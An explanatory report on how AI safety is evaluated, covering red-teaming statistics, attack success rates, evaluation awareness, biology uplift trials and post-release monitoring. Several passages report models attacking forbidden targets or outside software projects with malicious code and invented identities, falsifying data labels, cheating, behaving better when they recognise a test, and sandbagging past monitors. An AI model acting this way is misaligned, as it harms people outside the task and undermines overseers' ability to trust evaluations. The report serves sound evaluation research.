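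A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders who report a flaw. OpenAI now pays up to nearly $172,000 for exceptional critical flaws, according to Ticong (2026), *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties*. The sponsor normally hears only from people who found something, so it doesn't learn how many others looked, where or for how long. A red team can record all of this. Contests like Gray Swan's pay for successes, like a bounty, but also log the failed attempts.

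Bullwinkel and colleagues write that benchmarks measure existing notions of harm, while a red team can find new ones. At Microsoft, separate teams do the benchmarking and the red-teaming. The difference is less clear when an evaluator sends a model a fixed list of attack prompts, has a program score the replies and calls this red-teaming. AdvBench, a widely reused set of 520 harmful requests, is suited to this kind of testing.

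Such a test is closer to a benchmark, because its tasks and scoring rule are fixed. Whoever wrote the prompts may have searched hard for them, but nobody is searching during the test, because a refusal of one prompt doesn't change the next. An automated test can still be a search if the program uses each refusal to rewrite its next prompt. A person who just reads prompts from a sheet is not searching.

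*How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026), a guide from the company Scale AI, combines a fixed set of prompts with more open-ended testing. The leading open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) gave harmful answers to 44% of the 1,849 prompts. None of the closed frontier models reached 16%, and two gave harmful answers to fewer than 1%. Like benchmark scores, these figures are useful for comparing models. The guide also recommends letting the model write and run code as an attacker would, then having security experts judge the result, which leaves more room for discovering new failures.

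The distinction between red-teaming and testing against a fixed list of attacks matters because lists become outdated. Developers can train against known attacks, and attackers invent new ones. Dziemian and colleagues turned 2,679 successful attacks from their competition into a benchmark, but they plan to keep holding competitions because newer attacks can easily get past defences that scored perfectly on older tests. Blocking all 2,679 attacks therefore doesn't show that a developer can stop new ones.

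### What an attack success rate measures

Red teams often report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that a human or automated judge marks as successful. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that people often compare these rates when they shouldn't. A comparison is sound if both rates estimate the same kind of quantity and both estimate it accurately. The first condition covers matters such as the attacker's resources and how repeated attempts are counted. The second requires prompts that really ask for something harmful and a judge whose errors don't favour one side.

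Repeated tries can greatly raise the measured success rate of an attack, even though the chatbot is no less safe. Suppose a chatbot complies with a certain harmful request once in every hundred tries. A tester who asks once has a 1% chance of success. A tester who asks 392 times and counts the request as a success if any reply is harmful has a chance of 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%.

The number 392 comes from a real study that reported a success rate of 89% for its new attack method and 31% for an older one. The new method was scored on the best of 392 replies to each request, while the older one was scored on a single reply after 500 steps of refining its prompt. Chouldechova and colleagues tested repetition alone by sending 160 plain requests to a small Llama 2 model 50 times each, with increased randomness and no attack. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success. In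 an earlier study, the best of 17 attack methods had reached 88% on that model with about as many tries. The two studies used different judges, so the five-point gap is approximate, but the sophisticated attack clearly needs to be compared with more than a single plain request.

Some of those 160 requests weren't harmful either. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Ten were about political activities, and Chouldechova and colleagues thought that complying with only one of these would clearly break OpenAI's rules.

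The judge's errors can make two equally safe systems appear to differ in safety. In the example below, based on one in their paper, two assistants each give 100 replies, 50 of them harmful, and the judge labels 80 of each assistant's replies correctly.

| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies | 50 | 50 |
| Harmful replies that the judge catches | 38 | 45 |
| Harmless replies that the judge wrongly flags | 8 | 15 |
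| Reported attack success rate | 46% | 60% |

Assistant B looks much worse because the judge flags its replies more readily. The judge's overall accuracy would not reveal this problem, so Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's errors separately for each system.

In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) found that the choice of automated judge can change which model appears more vulnerable. They ran one attack on two Llama models and gave the same 1,040 replies to eight judges. One judge put the success rate at 4.4% for Llama 2 and 1.9% for Llama 3, while another put it at 3.5% for Llama 2 and 7.7% for Llama 3. The researcher who labelled the replies by hand found little difference, at 4.2% and 5.0%. The second judge had mostly flagged refusals that mentioned bombs or weapons.

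One person's labels may be wrong, and the first judge's gap could be due to chance. The eight judges also agreed on 928 of the 1,040 replies. But when attacks rarely succeed, a few dozen disputed replies are enough to change which model looks safer. Large differences are more reliable. All eight judges rated a second attack, which tampers with the model's internals, at least 58 percentage points above the first. Of the 76 red-teaming papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, only five developed their own definition of harm and 23 gave none, so readers often can't tell what was counted in a reported rate.

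Even in a well-run competition, the success rate depends on which attempts are counted. Dziemian and colleagues divided successes by all attempts, including those participants made privately before submitting an attack for judging, and got 3.2% overall. Dividing by the 67,634 submissions would give 12.8%. Rates by model ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The organisers hid the models' names and used the same scenarios for all of them, so a gap that wide probably reflects a real difference, though participants could put more effort into some models than others. Joining late can also affect a model's rate. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), which describes an earlier Gray Swan contest, warns that OpenAI's o3 may have an inflated rate for this reason.

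### The value of a single failure

A red team can be useful without measuring how often a failure happens. Chouldechova and colleagues say their criticism doesn't apply to red-teaming that serves as an "existence proof", which shows that a failure can happen. If a developer believes its assistant never reveals one customer's records to another, a single confirmed leak disproves that, however many attempts it took. Microsoft's engineers could likewise update the faulty video component and isolate it from the network without knowing how often anyone would have exploited it.

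Failures of the model itself are harder to act on. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that after one harmful reply, a team may not know how likely it is to recur, why it happened or which other prompts would cause it. People may also disagree about whether the reply was harmful. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* points out that red-team reports rarely cover what a motivated person could have done with an ordinary web search, so a dangerous-looking reply may add little to what was already available.

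A single failure found by red-teaming gives the developer something to investigate. To decide whether to fix it before other failures, the developer needs a rough estimate of how often it happens and how much damage it does. To check whether a fix worked, the developer has to repeat the attack many times before and after the fix, using the same judge and counting method. The red team should then look for a way around the fix, since a model can learn to refuse one wording and still comply with another.

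## What a finding of no harm can show

If a red team attacks a chatbot for a week and finds nothing, or the chatbot refuses every prompt in a safety benchmark, the chatbot may be safe. But an unsafe chatbot can produce the same result by chance, or because the tests were unlikely to expose the problem. Readers often get too little detail to tell which has happened. The summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 states that the company had not found evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak (a jailbreak is a way around a model's safeguards). That sentence doesn't include the number of attempts, so a reader can't tell from it how extensively people had tried to find one.

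### How luck can produce a clean result

If a model has probability p of doing something harmful on each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no harm in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. For example, a model that gives a harmful reply once in 1,000 tries has a chance of 0.999⁵²⁰, or about 59%, of giving no harmful replies to 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench.

After a clean result, an evaluator wants to know how high the true rate of harmful replies could still be. Statisticians usually answer with the rate at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives an upper bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Hanley and Lippman-Hand set out this "rule of three" in 1983, and medical researchers use it when nobody in a trial has a bad reaction. For 520 prompts,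 the bound is 0.57%, or one harmful reply in 174.

The table gives the chance that a model passes with no harmful replies at all.

| True rate of harm | 250 prompts | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8.1% | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% |

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this arithmetic to eight published test sets of 250 to 2,100 prompts. Kaur works at APIsec Research Labs, the research group of a security vendor, but anyone can check the calculations. To keep the chance of missing a harm below 5%, an evaluator needs 299 prompts if the harm occurs once in 100 tries and 2,995 if it occurs once in 1,000. Most of the eight sets are therefore large enough to detect a harm at the higher rate, but none is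 large enough for the lower one. Comparing two models takes even more prompts, about 3,700 per model for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between harm rates of 1% and 0.5%.

Small samples are enough to detect frequent behaviour. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran Claude Mythos 5 through a hacking challenge 43 times. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of those runs the model went beyond the challenge and took actions that affected real people and organisations. At that rate, ten runs would have had about a 90% chance of revealing the problem.

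Rare behaviour is easy to miss in a small number of runs. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes results from Apollo Research, which gave models a simulated research task and checked whether they falsified data labels. GPT-5.6 Sol falsified labels in 36 of 100 runs, and GPT-6 Astra in 17 of 10,000. If Apollo had run Astra only 100 times, it would have had an 84% chance of seeing no falsified labels and might have reported that Astra never falsifies them.

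### Weighing a clean result

An evaluator deciding how far to change their mind also needs to know how an acceptable model would have done on the same test, which the upper bound does not show. Let q₁ be the chance that one trial elicits harm from an unsafe model, and q₀ the same chance for an acceptable one. q₀ is rarely zero, because some rate of minor harm may be tolerable and judges sometimes flag harmless replies. The chance of n clean trials is (1 − q₁)ⁿ for the unsafe model and (1 − q₀)ⁿ for the acceptable one. The likelihood ratio is the first divided by the second, [(1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀)]ⁿ.

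To update a belief, the evaluator multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by this ratio. A ratio of 0.1 cuts those odds to a tenth, while a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged. The next table starts from even odds. Its figures, several of them from Kaur, are illustrative and were not measured from any real procedure.

| Procedure that finds no harm | q₁ | q₀ | Trials | Likelihood ratio | Chance the model is unsafe, starting from 50% |
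|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark, fairly common harm | 1% | 0.5% | 520 | 0.07 | 7% |
| Benchmark, rare harm | 0.1% | 0.05% | 520 | 0.77 | 44% |
| Red team that breaks mostly unsafe models | 90% | 10% | 1 | 0.11 | 10% |
| Red team that breaks nearly everything | 90% | 85% | 1 | 0.67 | 40% |
| Red team that breaks both equally often | 90% | 90% | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Red team that rarely breaks anything | 2% | 1% | 1 | 0.99 | 50% |

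The red team that breaks both kinds of model nine times out of ten is just as likely to fail against an unsafe model as against an acceptable one. The ratio is 0.1/0.1 = 1, and it stays at 1 however many times the team repeats the exercise. Scoring an attack on the best of 392 replies, as in the study mentioned earlier, could produce equally high success rates against both kinds of model, so a high attack success rate is not enough to make a red team's failure reassuring.

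How small the ratio needs to be depends on the stakes. Suppose a regulator starts from even odds and thinks releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as needlessly delaying an acceptable one. The regulator should approve release only if the odds of the model being unsafe fall to 1 to 100, which requires a ratio of 0.01. If an acceptable model causes harm half as often as an unsafe one, reaching that ratio takes 915 trials without harm when the unsafe model causes harm in 1 in 100 trials, 9,204 when it does so in 1 in 1,000, and 92,097 when it does so in 1 in 10,000.

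Writing more prompts soon becomes impractical as a way to detect the rarest harms. Evaluators can instead make each trial more likely to expose a harm, for instance by using more skilled attackers. They can also count warning signs, such as partly harmful answers, which should appear more often than the full harm. But they have then measured only the warning signs, and must argue separately that these are related to the harm.

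The same calculation shows that a single harmful reply can be evidence for or against a model's safety, depending on the rates being compared. If the choice is between rates of 1% and 0.5%, the unsafe model should produce about five harmful replies in 520 and the acceptable one between two and three. Seeing only one is about 0.15 times as likely from the unsafe model as from the acceptable one, so it is evidence that the model is acceptable. If the choice is between 0.1% and 0.05%, one harmful reply is 1.5 times as likely from the unsafe model, so it is evidence that the model is unsafe. These calculations concern how often a harm happens, not whether it can happen.

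### What counts as one trial

Everything above depends on n, the number of independent trials, which evaluators can easily overcount. If an expert sends a chatbot 100 prompts, adapting each one to the last reply, and never gets past its safeguards, treating these as 100 independent trials would give an upper bound of about 3%. But if the expert started with a bad idea, all 100 prompts may share it. Kaur argues that the whole campaign is one trial, and that a second trial requires starting again with a different person or random seed and nothing carried over.

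With n = 1, the upper bound is 1 − 0.05, or 95%, so one failed campaign rules out, at the usual level of confidence, only that such campaigns succeed more than 95% of the time. Five failed campaigns by separate teams would lower the bound to 45%. A single campaign can still be strong evidence, as in the third row of the table above, but only if there is good reason to think the same team would have broken an unsafe model.

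Benchmarks have a milder version of this problem, because they often include many rephrasings of the same request. A model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. Suppose each family of rephrasings contains m prompts, each result has variance σ², and any two results in a family have correlation ρ. The family's total then has variance mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ², which is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times the variance for m independent prompts. Statisticians call this factor the design effect and divide the number of prompts by it to get an effective sample size.

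Suppose a test has 520 prompts in 26 families of 20. If ρ, the correlation within families, is 0, the prompts are independent and the effective sample size is 520. If ρ is 1, each family counts as a single prompt and the effective size is 26. Even a ρ of 0.1 gives a design effect of 2.9 and an effective size of about 179, which raises the upper bound from 0.57% to roughly 1.7%. This is an approximation, and a careful report would use a statistical model that includes the correlation directly. When no reply is harmful, the results don't vary, so the evaluator can't estimate ρ from them and has to use other models or earlier tests.

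The evaluator also has to say what the rate counts, such as prompts or replies. Kaur's example is the model card for Claude 2, a 2023 model, in which Anthropic reported harmful replies to four of 328 prompts. Anthropic had sampled five replies to each prompt, and for one of the four, only about half of the replies were harmful. The card therefore gives the share of prompts that can produce harmful replies, but not the share of replies that are harmful, which is closer to what users experience.

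Clustering also limits what a large number of runs can show. In another version of Apollo's research task, the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would do, and Astra falsified no labels in 20,000 runs. The rule of three gives an upper bound of about one in 6,700 on the rate of falsification. But all the runs used one simulated task, so the bound applies to that task with that explanation, not to dishonesty in general.

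### Checking that the test could have found the harm

A medical laboratory that tests blood for a virus also tests a sample known to contain it. If that sample comes back negative, something is wrong with the procedure. An AI evaluator can do the same with a *positive control*, a model known to have the ability or fault in question. If separate red teams break the control in 18 of 20 campaigns, q₁ is about 90%, and their failure to break a new model is some evidence that it lacks the ability or fault. Estimating q₀ is harder because it requires a model already known to be acceptable. Kaur suggests using the highest plausible value of q₀, which gives a cautious estimate of how strong the evidence from a clean result is.

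An older model can sometimes serve as the control. OpenAI gave its models very difficult hacking challenges and planted an easier target in the surrounding infrastructure, which they had no permission to enter. At its highest reasoning setting, and without the safeguards used in the product, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the forbidden target in 55.4% of runs, while GPT-6 Astra never did. Sol's attacks show that the test can bring out this behaviour, which makes Astra's result more informative.

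In its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI cited the zero as support for calling Astra its "most aligned model". In the system card, it cautioned that the zero "does not establish" that Astra would respect every limit in real settings, because the test involved only two planted services and unusually hard challenges. The caution is right, and it would have helped readers of the announcement.

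A related problem is that evaluators need tasks a model fails before they can say it lacks a dangerous ability. In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had previously evaluated had solved, and METR reported that it could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities with these tasks. METR still thought Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but for that judgement it also relied on past trends and information from Anthropic.

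### When the test differs from real use

A finding of no harm covers only the kinds of situation the evaluator tested. If a model is harmless in English but dangerous in Welsh, an English test will show no harm however many prompts it includes. Kaur compared the prompts in two attack benchmarks with 9,089 real chatbot queries and found that the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. This is unsurprising, since attacks should look different from ordinary requests. It confirms that these benchmarks don't represent everyday use, but they could still resemble what real attackers send.

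Testing one model in two similar situations gives better evidence. In OpenAI's hacking test, GPT-6 Astra never went after the forbidden target. AISI also gave it hard hacking challenges, in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra sometimes attacked unrelated open-source software projects, for example by contributing malicious code or inventing identities to deceive the developers. It did this in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled out internet access. Both organisations were testing whether Astra stays within its task, but OpenAI's result alone would not have warned readers about the attacks AISI found.

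OpenAI tried to make testing more like real use by replaying 54,218 coding tasks that its own staff had given to earlier models. For each task, it kept the conversation up to the final turn and had the new model, Astra, continue from there, while another AI system simulated the tools' responses. An automated monitor flagged 34 of Astra's continuations as serious misbehaviour, such as deleting stored data without asking, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. At Astra's rate, a test of 520 tasks would have had a 72% chance of producing no such flags.

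Neither model triggered the monitor's highest level, which is for misbehaviour that is part of a wider harmful plan. By the rule of three, the rate of such flags is below about one in 18,000. The monitor had raised this level on synthetic cases built to test it, so OpenAI had a positive control here too. However, the monitor relied on the model's written reasoning to detect misbehaviour, and OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning was less likely than its predecessor's to include incriminating information. OpenAI's staff also use the model differently from the public, so the company treats the result as a guide to internal risk more than external risk.

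### Models that recognise a test

Even a realistic test can mislead if the model works out that it is a test. Nolan's *‘I think you’re testing me’* (2025) reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often understood when it was being tested. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) described a model that recognised a web-research benchmark and decrypted its answers. That kind of recognition makes a model look more able than it is. On a safety test, the worry is that a model behaves well only because it thinks someone is checking, or deliberately does badly to hide an ability (sandbagging).

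The newest models recognise more often that they are being evaluated. Apollo Research found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning setting, and in 50.6% at Astra's highest setting. Apollo had three days for its tests and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the system card, says that in November 2026 OpenAI reported still more signs of awareness in the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra.

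Anthropic checks whether its models recognize that they are being tested even when they don't say so. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal computations reviews each test conversation, and a judge then scores whether awareness of the test shaped a real choice. The judge found that it did in 43% of conversations for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, takes these figures from the model's system card and objects that Anthropic reports little about which way the choices changed, or by how much.

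Recognizing a test doesn't always make a model behave better. OpenAI notes that a model may be careless because it believes it is in a toy environment. In AISI's hacking simulation, Astra often considered that the scenario might be fake, and sometimes correctly spotted inaccuracies in it. If Astra attacked outside projects only when it had rightly concluded that they were fake, the 60 attacks would be weaker evidence of danger. AISI doesn't yet know whether that happened.

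One small experiment measured the effect directly. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, another LessWrong post, peralice (2026) gave Claude models a task designed to tempt them into cheating. In some runs, the prompt began with an extra line identifying the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Adding this line cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The author spent only a couple of days on the work and calls it very tentative, and the comparison covers a single task.

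If those rates are right, though, the extra line makes a clean result far more likely. With the original prompt, Fable 5.2 would get through 20 runs without cheating about once in 4,000 attempts. With the extra line, it would do so almost a quarter of the time, because q₁ falls from 34% to 7% even though the model is the same. A positive control may not reveal this problem. If the control is an older model that doesn't change its behaviour under test, evaluators will overestimate how well their procedure works on a newer model that does.

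Discarding the runs in which the model mentioned being tested would raise the upper bound, but probably not by enough to correct for this. If it removed half of 520 clean runs, the bound would rise from 0.57% to about 1.1%. Scenarios that offer an obvious chance to misbehave are also the most likely to look like tests, so the discarded runs may be the ones that mattered most. The remaining runs can also include some in which the model recognised the test without writing it down.

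Replaying real tasks makes models less likely to show awareness of being evaluated, but some still do. In OpenAI's 54,218 replayed tasks, Astra's reasoning showed this awareness 9.6% of the time, far less than in Apollo's tests. The figure was 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original conversations, which came from a mix of models. When OpenAI looked only at tasks where neither model had shown signs of awareness, Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, compared with 53% fewer across all the tasks. Awareness that the models put into words therefore doesn't explain Astra's advantage.

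Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, is harder to check in this way. When OpenAI instructed Astra to sandbag, the model could do so without being caught by monitors built to detect it. Because Astra was following instructions, the experiment is not evidence that it sandbags unprompted. But it does mean that evaluators can no longer trust a low score on a test of dangerous abilities just because a monitor found nothing suspicious in the model's reasoning.

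## Studies of people using the system, and monitoring after release

Suppose a chatbot correctly explains how to keep human cells alive in a dish. A benchmark would mark the answer as correct, and a red team might record it as help with dangerous biology. But a beginner who reads the answer may misunderstand it, forget to ask about something important or contaminate the dish. A test that examines only the model's output can't detect these mistakes, however many prompts it includes.

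Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Reality Check*, call a system's immediate outputs its first-order effects. Second-order effects are the longer-term results of using it, such as changes in how people behave or work. Evaluators can study effects on people in three ways:

- A *human-uplift study* is an experiment that compares how well people do a task with and without an AI system.
- A *field test* observes ordinary users working with a system in realistic conditions.
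- *Monitoring after release* gathers evidence from real use, including usage logs, reports of harm and reports of faults.

### Capability, human interaction and systemic impact

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh et al., 2023) sorts safety evaluations into three layers, each covering more of the context than the one before. The table adapts the paper's example of dangerous biological information and adds the types of study that can assess each layer.

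| Layer | What an evaluator might ask | Types of study |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Can the system produce harmful biological information? | Benchmarks, red-teaming |
| Human interaction | How hard is it for someone to use that information, deliberately or by accident? | Uplift studies, field tests, usage monitoring |
| Systemic impact | How might a biological agent made this way spread? | Pilot releases, studies of society after release, forecasts |

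The layers overlap. For example, a red team that records how much effort each attack took also learns something about human interaction. The systemic layer includes effects too small to notice in any one user, such as millions of people's writing becoming slightly more alike. Before release, evaluators can only forecast these effects, as they do in an impact assessment.

### How an uplift study works

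The most rigorous uplift studies are randomised controlled trials, in which participants are randomly assigned to work with or without the AI. If people chose for themselves, the most motivated might pick the AI, and their motivation could explain any difference in results. Despite the name "uplift", a trial can also show that AI makes people worse at a task.

The participants should resemble the people in the threat model, which states who might cause which harm and by what means. Much of the worry about AI and biological weapons concerns beginners, so a trial with experienced virologists would not address that worry. The control group usually keeps ordinary internet access, because the evaluator wants to know what AI adds to what people can already find. Keeping this group away from AI is hard. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, warns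 that search engines now include AI, that participants can use chatbots at home, and that the two groups may share information.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. AI models had already outperformed experts on written biology tests, and the trial tested whether this ability helped beginners do practical work. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them all four hours of training in using chatbots. A statistician then randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without their safety classifiers (filters that detect dangerous requests) so that the trial could measure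 more of what the models could contribute.

The participants worked alone for eight weeks, in up to 39 four-hour sessions. The main outcome was whether they finished three tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus not known to cause disease. They received goals but no instructions. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had made them.

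In the AI group, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) finished all three tasks, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group. More AI users succeeded at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. A statistical model that pooled the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers added this analysis because few people had finished all three tasks, so it deserves less weight than the outcome they registered in advance.

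Tests on a computer had suggested a much larger effect. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), 57 beginners worked through biology benchmarks, including one that Hong and colleagues had used to choose their models. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares uplift studies, puts the beginners' gain in accuracy from AI at 4.16 times. The two ratios aren't directly comparable, because one measures accuracy on questions and the other measures success in a laboratory. But both studies used models of about the same generation, so much of the gap probably comes from the kind of task.

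The participants' records suggest some reasons. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, errors a beginner may not notice. Both groups rated YouTube their most helpful resource, perhaps because a video can show what healthy cells look like. People who used AI more were no more successful at growing cells. Between the second and eighth weeks, AI users became less convinced that AI was helping them, while people in the internet group became more convinced that it would have helped. A survey of people without access would therefore have been a poor substitute for the trial.

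### How many participants are enough

The lack of a significant difference in the trial does not mean that AI made no difference. Statisticians call a study's chance of detecting a real effect its power. The usual approximation for the number of people needed in each group is

n ≈ (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the expected success rates in the two groups. Setting z₁ to 1.645 keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and setting z₂ to 1.282 gives 90% power. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. For those rates, the formula gives about 72 people per group, close to the 75 they calculated.

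The tasks were much harder than expected. If AI doubled the odds of success from the 6.6% seen in the internet group, about 12.3% of AI users would finish. Detecting that difference would take roughly 440 people per group, and the researchers calculate that their trial had only a 36% chance of detecting it.

The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two completion rates is 0.24 to 2.62. Even at a ratio of 2.62, more than four in five beginners would still fail, so the trial is good evidence that these models did not make most beginners competent within eight weeks. It is much weaker evidence that the models did not double the small number who succeed, and a regulator might worry most about that possibility.

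### Cost, delay and ethics

The participants attended an average of 37 sessions each and spent about 22,600 hours in the laboratory in total, and the researchers paid them by the hour. The results came out in February 2026, six months after the last session. The models in the trial are now well over a year old, so the results cannot show how much current models would help a beginner.

The AI available to participants also changed during the trial, because the AI group could use new models that OpenAI and Anthropic released in the last weeks. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends fixing the model version. This makes the result easier to interpret, but the model may be outdated by the time the study ends.

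Ethics limits what such a trial can test. Researchers can't ask beginners to make a dangerous virus, so they use a safer one and argue that the skills are similar. An ethics board approved Hong and colleagues' trial, and outside advisers considered whether publishing the results was a risk. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which a real attacker would have to do. A study of people working alone also doesn't show what a group could achieve. Guidance on these choices is still developing, and NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a November announcement, invites public comment on a draft.

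### Field tests and the ARIA pilot

An uplift study measures performance on a task the researchers set. Users in a field test have more freedom to decide what to ask and when they are satisfied, so the test can uncover problems that nobody wrote a task for.

NIST included a field test in the pilot of its ARIA programme (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI) because red-teaming can expose harmful behaviour but cannot directly show whether people encounter it in regular use (NIST, *AI Evaluations*, 2024). Five organisations submitted seven applications for the pilot (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, 2025). The applications were for planning meals, planning travel or discussing television series without revealing the plot.

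NIST tested the applications through model testing, red-teaming and field testing. For the meal planner, model testing used eight scripted prompts, such as a request for hamburgers and hot dogs that suit someone with a nut allergy. Red-teamers tried to make the planner suggest ingredients that the user had ruled out. Field testers planned a meal to suit their own diet, stopped when they had what they needed and filled in a questionnaire. Annotators then read conversations from all three and labelled the problems. NIST (2025) combined the labels and questionnaires into scores from 0 to 10, where a higher score means more risk that the application doesn't work as intended.

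| Type of test | Travel planner | TV guide | Meal planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red-teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |

Results can be compared only within a column, since each column is a different application doing a different task. The meal planner did much worse on the script than with field testers. *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) suggests that users may have missed faults, that the model may handle isolated prompts badly, or that the script may not have resembled real requests.

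Most of the gap between the field testers' score and the scripted score probably comes from differences between the conversations, rather than from users missing faults. Annotators scored the field testers' conversations at 3.56, much closer to the testers' own 2.03 than to the 6.30 from the script. If the testers had just overlooked faults, the annotators should have found them. However, the script had only eight prompts, so a few bad answers could have had a large effect. Those eight prompts also determined the meal planner's overall result, because NIST's overall score for each application is the highest of its three test scores.

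The TV guide had the opposite pattern, with its worst score in the field test. Its risk score, based on field testers' answers, was 0 for revealing spoilers but 5 for being unhelpful, incomplete and dissatisfying. It may have avoided spoilers by telling people very little. An evaluation that counted only leaked spoilers would have missed how unhelpful testers found it.

Greenberg and colleagues had questionnaires from only 19 field testers, whereas NIST had originally suggested that ARIA might involve several thousand people over multiple sessions. The scores have no uncertainty estimates, so the researchers advise against using them to rank models. NIST describes the setting as "pseudo-real world conditions" because people were using the applications for a test. The questionnaire asked testers how likely they were to cook the recommended meal, which is weaker evidence than observing whether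 they cooked it.

### Monitoring after release

After release, evaluators can study people who use a system for their own purposes. Suppose a health assistant sometimes recommends twice the correct dose of a children's medicine. *Usage analysis*, the study of patterns in logs or samples of conversations, might show that thousands of parents ask about doses. An *incident report* might describe a child who became ill after following the advice. An outside pharmacist might submit a *flaw report* with a prompt that reproduces the error, perhaps before anyone has been hurt.

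Monitoring can detect harms too rare to appear in tests before release. If a dangerous reply occurs once in 100,000 conversations, a service with a million conversations a day will produce about ten such replies a day. Someone still has to recognise them, which is difficult if the log ends when the user closes the app and nobody reports what happened next.

Reports are useful for discovering problems but can't show how common they are. If incident reports double in a month, the system may have become more dangerous, or it may have gained users or press attention. Public collections such as the AI Incident Database have helped researchers identify risks, as Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues note, but the number of entries doesn't measure how often harm occurs. Reports are also hard to act on if they don't identify the version of the system. Schwartz and colleagues write that many organisations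 lack the skills to turn reviews and complaints into product changes.

Usage data can also suggest effects that don't exist. Suppose 40% of people who live alone are lonely, compared with 10% of those who live with others, and a chatbot has no effect on either group. If 70% of its heavy users live alone, then 31% of heavy users will be lonely (0.7 × 40% + 0.3 × 10%). If only 20% of light users live alone, then 16% of light users will be lonely. A developer comparing heavy and light users might conclude that the chatbot nearly doubles loneliness, when the whole difference comes from who chooses to use it heavily, a problem called confounding.

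The developer could correct for living arrangements if it knew them, but other causes might remain. It could get better evidence by giving a new feature to a random half of its users and comparing what happens to them with what happens to the other half. That is a randomised trial on the public, so it raises questions of consent, especially if the developer suspects the feature is harmful.

### Checking cheaper tests against studies of people

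Developers can't run an eight-week trial for every new model, but an occasional trial could show which cheaper tests to trust. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) proposes deriving benchmarks from large, rigorous uplift studies. Field tests could also improve benchmarks. For example, NIST could replace its scripted meal prompts with real requests from field testers.

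In Hong and colleagues' trial, AI users struggled to assemble DNA because the models recommended wrong sequences and materials. An evaluator could turn that step into a quick benchmark and run it on each new model. To interpret the scores, the evaluator would need to know how much more successful people are in the laboratory when they use a higher-scoring model.

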